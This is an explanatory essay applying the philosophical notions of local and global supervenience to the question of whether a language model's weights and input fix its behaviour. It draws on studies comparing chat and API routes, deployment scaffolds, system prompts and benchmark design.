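# Local and global supervenience as models of what fixes an AI system's behaviour

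## Supervenience and the parts of a deployed language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its architecture and its weights, the numbers set during training, define that computation. Most people use a model through a service that adds software, instructions and stored information, so two services can run the same weights, receive the same message from a user and respond differently.

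Two people can send the same message to the same model weights and see different text on their screens. This can happen with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. According to Lin (2026), *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the company's official app uses server-side filters that monitor prompts and responses, and interrupt or overwrite responses on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who runs the same weights on another machine without the filters sees whatever the weights produce, though that text may still be evasive because training put part of the censorship into the weights.

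Researchers can compare services that use closed models only from the outside. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent fifty patients' questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 through both the ChatGPT website and the API, which programmers use to send requests to a model. Every session started with no memory or history. Responses averaged 377 words on the website and 268 through the API, and 76% of the website's responses contained a request for more information, against 54% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, such requests were more common through the API, at 77% against 52% on the website. The medical content varied much less between routes than the style did.

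Nobody outside the company can be sure that both routes ran the same weights. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, and they note that providers do not generally reveal which saved version of a model produced a given response. A shared name is weak evidence of shared weights. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast scored a pseudo-scientific claim at about 75 through the API and 72 on the web in November 2025. In a later round, under the same model name, the API score was still 75 but the web score had dropped to almost zero. Something behind the web page had changed, but the scores alone do not show whether it was the weights or something around them.

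The question is whether a model's weights and input are enough to fix its behaviour, or whether the rest of the setup is also needed. Philosophers have precise terms for questions of this kind.

### What supervenience means

A set of properties A *supervenes* on a set of properties B, called the *base*, when there cannot be a difference in A without a difference in B. The standard illustration, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), is a perfect forgery of El Greco's *A View of Toledo*, copied down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same size, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, because those properties supervene on the painting's microphysical makeup. Authorship and price do not supervene on that makeup, since El Greco did not paint the copy and it would sell for less at auction.

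One tests such a claim by holding the base fixed and looking for a difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* explains that if a perfect duplicate of a sculpture could be less beautiful than the original, then beauty depends partly on the surroundings. One then imagines changing one feature of the surroundings at a time, such as the sculpture's origin, its period or the judges' standards, until one has isolated the features that matter. Experiments on deployed models often have this structure, though the people who run them seldom use the word "supervenience".

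G. E. Moore stated a supervenience thesis in 1922 without using the term, which R. M. Hare applied to moral properties in 1952. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, and Jaegwon Kim distinguished weak from strong supervenience in the 1980s.

Those versions belong to *local* supervenience, also called individual supervenience, which compares one thing with another. *Global* supervenience compares whole possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. In words:

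- **Weak local supervenience:** within any one world, any two things alike in their B-properties are alike in their A-properties.
- **Strong local supervenience:** any two things alike in their B-properties are alike in their A-properties, even if they are in different worlds.
- **Global supervenience:** any two worlds with the same overall distribution of B-properties have the same overall distribution of A-properties.

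Let B(x, w) be the complete list of B-properties that x has in world w, and let B(w) be the pattern of B-properties across everything in w. Two worlds have the same B-pattern if we can pair the things in one with the things in the other, one to one, so that paired things have the same B-properties. A(x, w) and A(w) are defined the same way for A-properties.

- Weak local: ∀w ∀x, y ∈ w: B(x, w) = B(y, w) → A(x, w) = A(y, w)
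- Strong local: ∀w₁, w₂ ∀x ∈ w₁ ∀y ∈ w₂: B(x, w₁) = B(y, w₂) → A(x, w₁) = A(y, w₂)
- Global: ∀w₁, w₂: B(w₁) = B(w₂) → A(w₁) = A(w₂)

Kim also wrote the strong version with the operator □, "necessarily":

□∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

Anything that has an A-property F must have some B-property G such that, in every possible world, whatever has G also has F. Deleting the second □ gives the weak version. Kim's formulas are slightly more demanding than the definitions above, which do not require any single base property to guarantee F. Strong local supervenience entails global supervenience on the same base, but the reverse does not hold in general.

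Truth illustrates the difference between weak and strong supervenience. If two people in one world assert exactly the same propositions, then either both have said something true or neither has. But if one of them were in a world where the facts are different, one might be right and the other wrong. Having said something true therefore supervenes weakly but not strongly on what one has said. Accuracy on a benchmark of factual questions is similar. Two copies of a model that give the same answer to a question deserve the same mark, but a correct answer would have been wrong if the relevant facts had been different. An evaluator who wants to know what a model would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen needs strong supervenience.

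"Cannot" can also express a stronger or weaker necessity. Logic and mathematics guarantee that two perfect spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume. Two metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity, but only because a law of nature, the Wiedemann–Franz law, ties the two properties together. Both kinds of necessity apply to a language model. Given the weights and a sequence of tokens, the probabilities follow by arithmetic. Whether a particular server does the arithmetic properly and delivers the result to a user depends on physics and engineering, and either step can fail.

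Supervenience is covariation, and it does not by itself explain anything. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether someone called Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because a fact that cannot vary at all cannot vary while the T-shirt stays the same. The philosopher Simon Blackburn commented that the interesting thing about supervenience is "the reason why it holds". A proof that a model's behaviour supervenes on its weights and input would not show how the weights produce that behaviour, or whether a given response is due to the weights or the prompt.

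### One response, step by step

Suppose that a user types a request into a chat service: book the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday.

The service's software first puts the request at the end of a longer text. That text begins with the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from the operator. Anthropic's apps for its model Claude add one to every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. For current models, the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off; other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic earlier gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. The date matters for this user because "Friday" does not identify a particular day without it.

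The next parts are the earlier turns of the conversation and anything the service has retrieved from memory, such as the user's home airport. Lin distinguishes three meanings of "memory". Parametric memory is what training left in the weights. Contextual memory is whatever the current input contains. External memory consists of logs, profiles and documents that the product keeps outside the model. The home airport is in external memory, and it can affect the response only if the software copies it into the input.

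The software then joins the pieces into one sequence, with special markers to show which parts come from the operator, the user and the model. Different models need different markers, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that using the wrong ones would make performance drastically worse. A tokenizer cuts the sequence into *tokens*, short chunks of text that each have a number. The *full input* consists of all these tokens, and the user typed only the last few.

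The *inference engine* is the software that loads the weights and uses them to compute outputs. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from the sequence s, then converts the scores into probabilities P(t | s) for the next token t. A decoding rule picks one token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable one; other rules draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities or to some adjusted version of them. The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation with the same weights until the response is complete.

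In the flight example, the first completed text is probably a tool call, a request in a fixed format to search for flights, rather than a message to the user. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, carries out this request. It is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness runs the tool (in OpenAI's example, to list the files in a folder), appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this cycle until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

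The prompt grows with every round. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the model's context window limits how many tokens one computation can involve. The harness must therefore manage what stays in the prompt, which affects the input to later steps. A filter like those in DeepSeek's app may then change or block the text before the user sees it.

### Output, trajectory and act

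"Behaviour" could refer to three things in this story. The *output* is the tokens that the model produces at a step. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of outputs, tool calls and results in an environment. The *act* is what the system did in the world through those steps, in this case whether it got the user a seat on a plane.

Two runs can match in one of these three respects and differ in another. In a similar example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the booking system silently drops the request, there is no reservation, but the last output can be word for word the same as in a successful run. Even a full record of the trajectory does not settle how to describe the act. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while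 working on a flight-booking problem in the τ2-bench benchmark. The evaluation as written counted this as a failure, although Anthropic judged the solution better for the user.

A supervenience base large enough to fix a model's output may be too small to fix the act, such as making a reservation. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the weights and input "determine what the model does" when one means the next token and the other means the reservation.

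### Two ways to handle sampling

Random decoding looks like a counterexample to the claim that weights and input fix even the output. A model asked twice for its favourite colour, with nothing changed, may answer "Blue" the first time and "Green" the second. The two standard replies rest on interpretations that Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, calls idealized and literal.

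On the idealized interpretation, each token is a genuinely random draw from P(t | s). One can then treat the probability distribution itself as the behaviour, so that "Blue" and "Green" are two samples of the same behaviour. The base has to include the decoding settings, because changing the temperature (which controls how much randomness enters) changes the distribution. Beckers even treats one model under different settings as, in effect, different models.

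The drawback is that a single response doesn't reveal the distribution it came from. An observer without access to the probabilities has to estimate them by repeating the question, so Pu and colleagues asked each question three times by each route. When GPT-5.4 could search the web, two responses to the same question shared only 17–18% of their cited webpages if they came by the same route, and 10.9% if they came by different routes. Most of the disagreement between a website response and an API response was therefore ordinary variation between runs, and only the drop from about 17% to 11% is evidence that the routes differ.

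The literal interpretation starts from the fact that computers are deterministic machines. Their "random" numbers come from a program that expands a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that only looks random. *Heads or Tails* (2025) makes the point with a function Sample(P, r), which takes a distribution P and a number r between 0 and 1 and returns a token. Once r is an input, nothing random remains in the function. The method that most modern inference engines use, which *DiFR* (2025) sets out, is only a little more complicated:

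t = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T · zᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and zᵢ is a noise value that the engine computes from the seed. The engine picks the token with the highest total. At T = 0 the noise has no effect and the rule is greedy decoding. So the exact words of a response can supervene on a base that includes the seed. However, *DiFR* notes that small numerical errors in computing the scores can change the chosen token even when the seed is the same.

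Some evaluators already hold the randomness fixed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), two models of different sizes, Llama 1B and Llama 8B, receive the same noise values, so differences between their texts cannot come from different random draws.

The choice affects what it means to ask how a model would have responded to something else. Suppose a model answered "Blue" to a question about colour, and we want to know what it would have said if the question had been about food. On the idealized view, we can ask about food now, and the result is as good an answer as any. On the literal view, we must replay the original random numbers with the new question. Beckers prefers the idealized view, partly because it can be applied to any model without access to the sampler. That advantage is decisive for an outsider testing a commercial service, while an engineer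 who needs to reconstruct a particular bad response will find the seed more useful. On either view, a difference in wording between two runs does not by itself refute supervenience.

### The local and global theses

The two positions on deployed models both assume that randomness is handled in one of these ways. The **local thesis** is that any two running copies of a model, in the same world or in different ones, behave alike if they have the same weights and immediate input. On a narrow reading, the immediate input is the user's latest message; on a wide one, it is the full input. The **global thesis** is that behaviour is guaranteed to be the same only between whole worlds that also have the same deployment context, meaning the software, settings, prompts, memory and tools around the weights, as well as the users, connected systems and human oversight.

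## The case that weights and input fix behaviour

The local thesis is easiest to defend on its wide reading, where the immediate input is every token the model receives. The defence starts from a mathematical definition of a language model, which *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives as a function f: Σ* → Distr(Σ*), where Σ* is the set of all finite strings of tokens and Distr(Σ*) is the set of probability distributions over those strings. The function is total, so it gives a distribution for every possible prompt, and the prompt is its only argument. The definition does not include who wrote the prompt or which company runs the server.

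Beckers represents a model the same way in causal terms. The prompt is the only root variable, a variable with no causes inside the causal model, and each new token depends only on the tokens before it. If W stands for the weights, s for the full input and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the response, then

P(y₁, …, yₙ | W, s) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | W, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The model uses the same weights to compute every factor, and it keeps no record of one request that could affect the next. Inference engines store intermediate results to save time, but those results are functions of the weights and the tokens.

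### How the full input screens off the deployment

In the flight example, the system prompt, memory and tool results all reached the model as tokens. Tool descriptions also reach the model this way, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes the buffer holding these tokens as containing everything available to the model when it generates text.

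Philosophers of science have a term for the position that the full input occupies. In a book published in 1956, Hans Reichenbach said that C *screens off* A from E when

P(E | A & C) = P(E | C)

Once we know C, learning A does not change the probability of E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives a medical example. Suppose that unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Then, among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way. For a language model, let D be any fact about the deployment and t the next token:

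P(t | W, s, D) = P(t | W, s)

The deployment can still causally affect the response. In the example, unprotected sex still causes AIDS through infection, and a system prompt still changes the response through the tokens. The equation requires only that the deployment has no other way to affect the next token.

Some deployments have settings outside the weights and input that affect the output. Decoding settings alter the probabilities after the model has computed its scores. Some inference engines can also force a tool call to fit a required format by ruling out every token that would break it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, note that the engine vLLM can do this for certain tool calls. A tool's description then affects the choice of token directly as well as through the input text. A defender of the local thesis has to include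 all such settings in the base and treat a filter that blocks a finished response as acting after the output. The claim is still strong with those additions, because it implies that two deployments that send the same tokens to the same weights under the same decoding settings get the same distribution, however much they differ otherwise.

### One question and two system prompts

Suppose that two services run the same weights W. The first has the system prompt p₁, "Answer in English", and the second has p₂, "Answer in French". A user of each service asks the same question q: what colour is snow? With invented numbers, the probabilities that the response begins with "White" might be

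P("White" | W, p₁ + q) = 0.97

P("White" | W, p₂ + q) = 0.02

Both services have the same weights W and receive the same latest message q, but their outputs differ, so output does not supervene on weights plus latest message. W and q also don't screen off the deployment from the output. If half of all such questions go to each service, someone who knows only W and q should expect "White" with probability 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.495. Learning which service received the question changes that probability to 0.97 or 0.02.

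The pair is consistent with supervenience on weights plus full input, because p₁ + q and p₂ + q are different inputs. A counterexample would need two copies of the model that receive the same tokens but produce different distributions. Suppose the operator of a third service wrote no system prompt, but the service's software finds "Answer in French" in the user's saved preferences and inserts it at the same point with the same markers. The sequence is again p₂ + q, so the probability of "White" is again 0.02. Whether the instruction comes from an operator's policy or a user's preference can affect the output only if it changes the tokens.

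A milder version of this appears in official testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a custom prompt from the developer. The prompt only told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The problems were the same either way, so a record of the problems alone would leave out part of what produced the scores.

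### Weights as conditional dispositions

The weights and the architecture together fix the whole function f, which gives the output distribution for every possible input. Almost nobody who says that "the weights determine the behaviour" means the weights alone. The weights produce no text until they are run on an input, and in the example above the same weights produce English or French depending on the prompt.

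Philosophers call a property of this kind a *disposition*. The standard example is fragility, which a glass has even while it sits in a cupboard but shows only when something strikes it. Similarly, W has the disposition to answer in French when it receives p₂ + q, even while running in the English service. The weights fix the dispositions, and the deployment supplies the input that determines which of them shows.

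In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis relied on a principle that fits this picture. If two things are exact intrinsic duplicates, alike in every respect that does not involve their surroundings, and are subject to the same laws of nature, they have the same dispositions. Lewis applied the principle to merely possible things as well as actual ones, so it amounts to strong local supervenience for dispositions.

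Lewis used the principle to argue that a thing can be fragile even if it would not break when struck. In his example, a sorcerer owns a fragile glass that is a perfect duplicate of others from the same production line. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass unless something strikes it, in which case he immediately casts a spell that stops it from breaking. Lewis held that the glass is still fragile, because its duplicates are fragile and it does not differ from them. The filters in DeepSeek's app play a similar role to the sorcerer. They can overwrite a response that the same weights would deliver in full on another machine. On Lewis's principle, both copies of the weights have the disposition to produce that response. This case is in one way easier than the sorcerer's, because the spell changes the glass but the filter does not change the weights.

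Lewis also held that a disposition has a *causal basis*, a property of the thing that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response. For a glass, this is presumably some feature of its molecular structure. For a language model, it is the weights, and the stimulus is the token sequence. The rules the engine follows correspond to the laws of nature in Lewis's proviso. An engine that applied the wrong architecture to the same weights would compute a different function, so two copies count as duplicates only if their engines follow the same rules.

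"Disposition" can also mean, more loosely, a tendency that persists across many prompts. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and computed a "trust score", a measure of value alignment, for each combination. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model explained 21%, which the paper treats as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. The split depends on the choice of personas and models, and more extreme personas would probably have raised the persona's share. The local thesis is compatible with any split, because a persona prompt is part of the full input. It implies that a model has a definite response distribution for each input, but not that those distributions have anything in common.

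It also doesn't follow that anyone knows what the dispositions are. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that outputs under sampled conditions "do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them". A benchmark samples f at only some of its possible inputs, so two sets of weights could agree on every benchmark question and still differ on others.

### Keys, cities and extrinsic dispositions

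The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick rejects Lewis's principle. In the doctoral thesis *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), McKitrick argued that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can have one while its perfect duplicate lacks it. McKitrick developed the argument in a 2003 paper, which gives four marks of a disposition: a characteristic manifestation, circumstances that typically trigger it, a counterfactual that is typically true of things with the property, and a name of the form "the disposition to do such and such". A property with enough of these marks is probably a disposition. One then checks whether a change in the surroundings alone could remove it.

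One of McKitrick's examples, taken from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key that can open a certain door. If someone changes the lock, the key can no longer open that door, though the key itself hasn't changed. Another is a city that is vulnerable to air attack. If someone builds a defence system outside the city that shoots down every hostile aircraft, the city stops being vulnerable without any change inside it.

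Both examples have close counterparts in deployed models. A model that can book flights loses that ability if the airline changes its booking system. The defended city resembles a model behind a *classifier*, a separate program that screens requests for dangerous content. The same weights might answer a dangerous question on a private server but not through the company's service, where the classifier blocks the question before it reaches the model. CAISI distinguishes "system-level safeguards" such as classifiers from "model-level safeguards", which belong to the model itself.

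Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that the key and the city keep their dispositions and that the new surroundings only prevent those dispositions from showing. The key would still open the door if someone put the old lock back. Park adds that the key's shape and solidity already explain why the door opens, so an extra, extrinsic disposition would add nothing to the explanation.

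Any key would open the door if someone fitted a matching lock, so this reply implies that every key is disposed to open that door, which we would not say. Park also writes that the city would be vulnerable if the defence system were destroyed, which sounds like an admission that it is not vulnerable now.

A defender of the local thesis has a better reply, which is to give up the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic but keep the claim that their causal bases are. The abstract of *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases* (2010) distinguishes these two claims, which philosophers often conflate. When a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses its disposition to open this door, but it keeps its shape and therefore its disposition to open any lock of the old pattern. Likewise, a model's disposition to book a flight when asked is extrinsic because it involves an airline, but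 its disposition to produce particular tokens with a particular probability, given particular input tokens, involves nothing outside the model. McKitrick's examples therefore limit the local thesis to the claim that weights and input fix the output. Someone who claims that they fix the *act* has no good answer to the example of the changed lock.

### Why evaluators treat the model as the unit

Much of the local view's practical appeal is that it suits evaluators who want to measure a model separately from the software around it. SWE-bench is a benchmark that asks AI systems to fix real problems in public software projects. Its leaderboards accepted complete systems of every design, but its creators write that they were "initially interested in evaluating LMs primarily". For an "apples-to-apples" comparison, they added a list on which every model runs in the same minimal harness, with access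 to a command line and no other tools. That list is now the default view of SWE-bench's 500-problem Verified set. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on many models, adopted a minimal harness for the same test, saying that SWE-bench otherwise evaluates the harness and the underlying model together.

Evaluators who run different models in a shared harness hold constant the procedure that turns past events into the next input, not the input itself. The first prompt can be the same for every model, but each model's first command produces its own result, and the token sequences diverge from then on.

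Zhu and colleagues say that such a test supports a conditional claim that one model outperforms another under the declared reference setup. They compare it to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wing shapes in the same airflow and get figures that hold for that airflow. They add that an engine test bench can compare engines, whereas a Formula 1 lap time depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy together. Both are proper measurements, but someone choosing an engine wants the test bench result.

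The local view also suits claims about a model whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's API, and warned that tests through an API might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. People who download a model choose their own prompts, filters and tools, so the release fixes little beyond the weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practice largely assumes closed deployment and misses risks particular to open weights. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four of their proposed standards and most met none.

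Downloaders can change the weights as well. CAISI notes that techniques exist to remove a model's tendency to refuse, and it treats its own results, which rely on prompts alone, as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. On the local view, the altered model is a different model with different dispositions. This view is consistent, but a government worried about misuse has to consider every set of weights that someone could easily make from the released one.

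CAISI evaluates the bare model for some purposes but not others. When it measured the capabilities of closed models such as GPT-5.5, it used versions with system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. When it measured how well safeguards worked, it tested closed models with those safeguards on, as the public gets them. Testing the weights alone would miss a safeguard that consists of a separate classifier.

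### Whether "input" brings the deployment back in

A critic may say that the wide reading makes the local thesis true by definition. If system prompts, memory and tool results all count as input, then most of the deployment is already in the base, and the claim that weights and input fix behaviour is just the global thesis labelled as local. Adding to a base can only make supervenience easier to achieve, so the defender needs some limit on what counts as input.

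The input can be defined as the token sequence, which an engineer can log as it enters the model without first deciding which parts of the deployment matter. The sequence leaves out many facts, such as who owns the server, who is reading over the user's shoulder, and whether the user's flight is for a holiday or a funeral. The claim that weights and input fix behaviour is therefore not true by definition, because two runs with the same tokens, weights and decoding settings but different output distributions would refute it.

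The objection has more force for trajectories. Let sₖ be the full input at step k, yₖ the output at that step and hₖ everything that happened before sₖ was assembled. The probability of a whole trajectory of n steps, given the first input, is

∏ₖ₌₁ⁿ P(yₖ | W, sₖ) × ∏ₖ₌₂ⁿ P(sₖ | hₖ, D)

The weights appear only in the first product and the deployment only in the second. Given the full input at a step, the output is independent of the deployment. But given only the first input, the trajectory still depends on the deployment, because the harness and the outside world help to produce every later input. Suppose the agent from the earlier example searches for flights to Oslo twice, an hour apart, and the fares change in between. The agent may book different flights even if the weights and first input are identical.

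Memory works the same way over a long task. Zhu and colleagues note that a model may succeed while a key observation is still in its input and fail once the harness has removed that observation.

A defender could define the input to a trajectory as the whole list s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The thesis would then be true, but it would have the drawback the critic predicted, because anyone forecasting the trajectory would need to know in advance much of what the deployment was going to do. The local view is better suited to explaining past behaviour. An investigator needs only W, s₄₀ and the decoding settings to find out why an agent made a strange tool call at step 40, but would also need the deployment to predict what the agent will do next week.

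### Replication on the local view

If the local thesis is right, anyone with the same weights, tokens, decoding settings and seed can reproduce an output without the original company, harness or users. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this. It fixes the seeds and then treats the model as a function f: Σ* → Σ*, which returns one string for each prompt instead of a distribution. Similarly, someone with a complete log of an agent's run could replay step 40 without rebuilding the airline website the agent was using.

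The log must contain the full token sequence, because the user's question alone would not distinguish the English service from the French one. It must also contain the seed. Beckers points out that a sampler may take its seed from something as incidental as the time of day, and the model does not store it. Someone trying to replicate the behaviour without the seed can still sample many responses and compare the distributions.

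CAISI carried out a looser check of this kind. It ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, a compressed format that stores each weight with less precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. Rounded weights are different weights, and so a different base. To rule out errors in its setup and verify that the rounding did not significantly degrade performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. We would expect matching scores if the local thesis is true, but they are weaker evidence than matching text, since two runs can get the same number of questions right with different answers.

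Word-for-word replication also assumes that both machines do the arithmetic identically, since small numerical differences can change the output. Even if they do, the outputs are guaranteed to match only when the logged inputs are replayed. In a live rerun, the flight search may return new fares, and from that step on the model is responding to a different input.

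## The case that only the wider deployment fixes behaviour

A hospital that is thinking of giving patients a chatbot wants to know what the whole system will do in that hospital. Supporters of the global view hold that facts about the model cannot tell it, because one model can behave well in one deployment and badly in another. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour B as a function of three things:

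B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which here covers the prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface and tools. C, the "deployment context", covers the user population, the task domain and the structure of human oversight, but not the software and prompts, which belong to S.

### One model in two clinics

Their example is a model that helps with clinical decisions. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first response. Deployment B runs the same weights, but its scaffold makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, A answers the question as it stands, while B points out what information is missing and makes no recommendation until the user supplies it.

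Vishwarupe and colleagues call this a non-identifiability argument. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable from a kind of evidence if different values of the quantity would produce different evidence. All the evidence about M is the same for A and B, so it cannot reveal which of the two behaviours a patient will meet. Suppose there were a rule g that gave the behaviour from the weights alone. Then

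g(M) = f(M, S_A, C) and g(M) = f(M, S_B, C)

The right-hand sides differ, so no such rule exists. The argument fails only if S and C are fixed or make no difference, and Vishwarupe and colleagues think neither is typically true of systems in use.

In terms of supervenience, which Vishwarupe and colleagues do not use, their claim is that behaviour does not supervene on the weights. A defender of the wide reading of the local thesis can agree, since B's scaffold presumably works by giving the model different tokens. Vishwarupe and colleagues are arguing against a common inference from a benchmark score to a claim about a product. They distinguish four levels of evidence: the model as training left it, its responses to fixed inputs, its part in a longer interaction, and the working system with its policies and oversight. Most influential benchmarks belong to the second level, while claims that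 a product is aligned belong to the fourth.

The variable C can differ between two deployments even when the tokens are the same. Suppose a pharmacist checks every recommendation in one hospital and nobody does in another. The model may receive the same tokens in both and recommend the same dangerous combination of drugs. The pharmacist deletes the recommendation in the first hospital, but a patient takes the drugs in the second.

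Vishwarupe and colleagues also had two coders from outside the team examine what sixteen existing benchmarks measure. None of the benchmarks scored whether a response helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer. Even WildBench, which takes realistic tasks from more than a million logged conversations, scores only a single response to each.

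### Four system prompts on three models

Their experiment held each model fixed and changed only the system prompt. The first prompt set up a plain chatbot. The second made the model ask about missing information before answering, and the third made it propose a plan and wait for the user's approval. The fourth, the verification prompt, made it state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered fifteen medical, legal and technical questions under every prompt, which gave 60 transcripts per model and 180 in all. Twelve of the questions left out information that a good answer would need, and the other three were decoys that included it.

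The two coders did not know which prompt had been used for each transcript. They scored each transcript 0, 1 or 2 on three measures: whether the model dealt with missing information (clarification), whether the user could direct its method (steerability), and whether the response helped the user to check it (verification support). After a first round, they agreed on how to treat borderline cases and scored all 180 transcripts again. Where they still disagreed, the lower score was used. The average scores for the twelve incomplete questions were as follows.

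| Model | Measure | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Clarification | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| | Steerability | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| | Verification support | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | Clarification | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| | Steerability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | Verification support | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
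| Llama 4 Scout | Clarification | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | Steerability | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Verification support | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's average score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00, with all twelve transcripts receiving the top score. It had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. Llama scored highest on this measure as a plain chatbot, though the differences between its four averages were not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

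Switching from the plain prompt to the verification prompt raised Claude's score by 1.58, left GPT-4o's unchanged and lowered Llama's by 0.75. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. If the model and the prompt made separate contributions to behaviour, a score would be a sum, m + s, and the switch would change every model's score by the same amount. Because it doesn't, an evaluator can't measure models in one study and prompts in another and add up the results. Which model ranks best also depends on the prompt. Llama gave users the most help with checking under the plain prompt, and Claude did under the verification prompt.

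GPT-4o's average of 0.33 left plenty of room to rise, so the limits of the scale do not explain the result. The paper tested the effect of the prompts within each model and did not directly test the interaction between prompt and model. But under the verification prompt, Claude's twelve transcripts earned 24 points in total and GPT-4o's earned four, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because each average comes from only twelve transcripts.

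Despite this result, GPT-4o can respond to such a prompt, at least in an illustrative conversation that the paper prints separately from the blinded test. The conversation is about a patient on the blood-pressure drug lisinopril who asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. Under the verification prompt, GPT-4o lists its confidence, its assumptions and a blood test that would settle the matter. The paper rates this response as a 2.

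Claude's verification support was about as high on the decoys (0.75) as on the incomplete questions (0.79 across the four prompts). Vishwarupe and colleagues interpret this as a learned disposition to help users check answers whether or not they need it. A simpler explanation is that Claude was following the verification prompt, which includes an instruction to give such help on every question.

All four setups were system prompts, so the experiment changed the full input and left C roughly constant. The results are strong evidence that behaviour does not supervene on the weights alone, or on the weights and the latest message. However, a function of weights and tokens can easily produce an interaction, so the results are compatible with the wide version of the local thesis. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that users and oversight matter too, but they have no experiment to support that claim.

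They conclude that evidence at one level gives only an upper bound for claims at the levels above it, but their own numbers conflict with this rule. Claude's plain responses scored 0.42 for verification support, and a deployment with the right prompt scored 2.00, so a scaffold can make a system better than the bare model as well as worse.

### Whether only model-level tests scale

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only tests of models and their responses can scale. Such tests are easy to repeat, and different laboratories can compare the results. If every deployment has its own prompt, interface and users, a score from one will not help anyone compare models.

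They accept that comparison matters but say that current practice often puts comparability ahead of validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to make claims about. A benchmark of single responses is a useful and often necessary proxy for a model's capability, but a poor one for how a hospital's system will treat patients, and running it on more models does not change that. They propose standardising the scaffolds. If every laboratory ran its models under the same few declared setups, as in the experiment, interactive behaviour would be comparable too.

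That answers the objection about comparability better than the one about cost. Testing the twelve combinations of three models and four prompts with ten user groups would increase the number of transcripts from 180 to 1,800, all needing human coders. When factors interact, evaluators can't safely skip a combination and estimate its results from similar ones. Standard scaffolds also bring back a version of the original problem, because a hospital's own scaffold will not be one of the standard ones.

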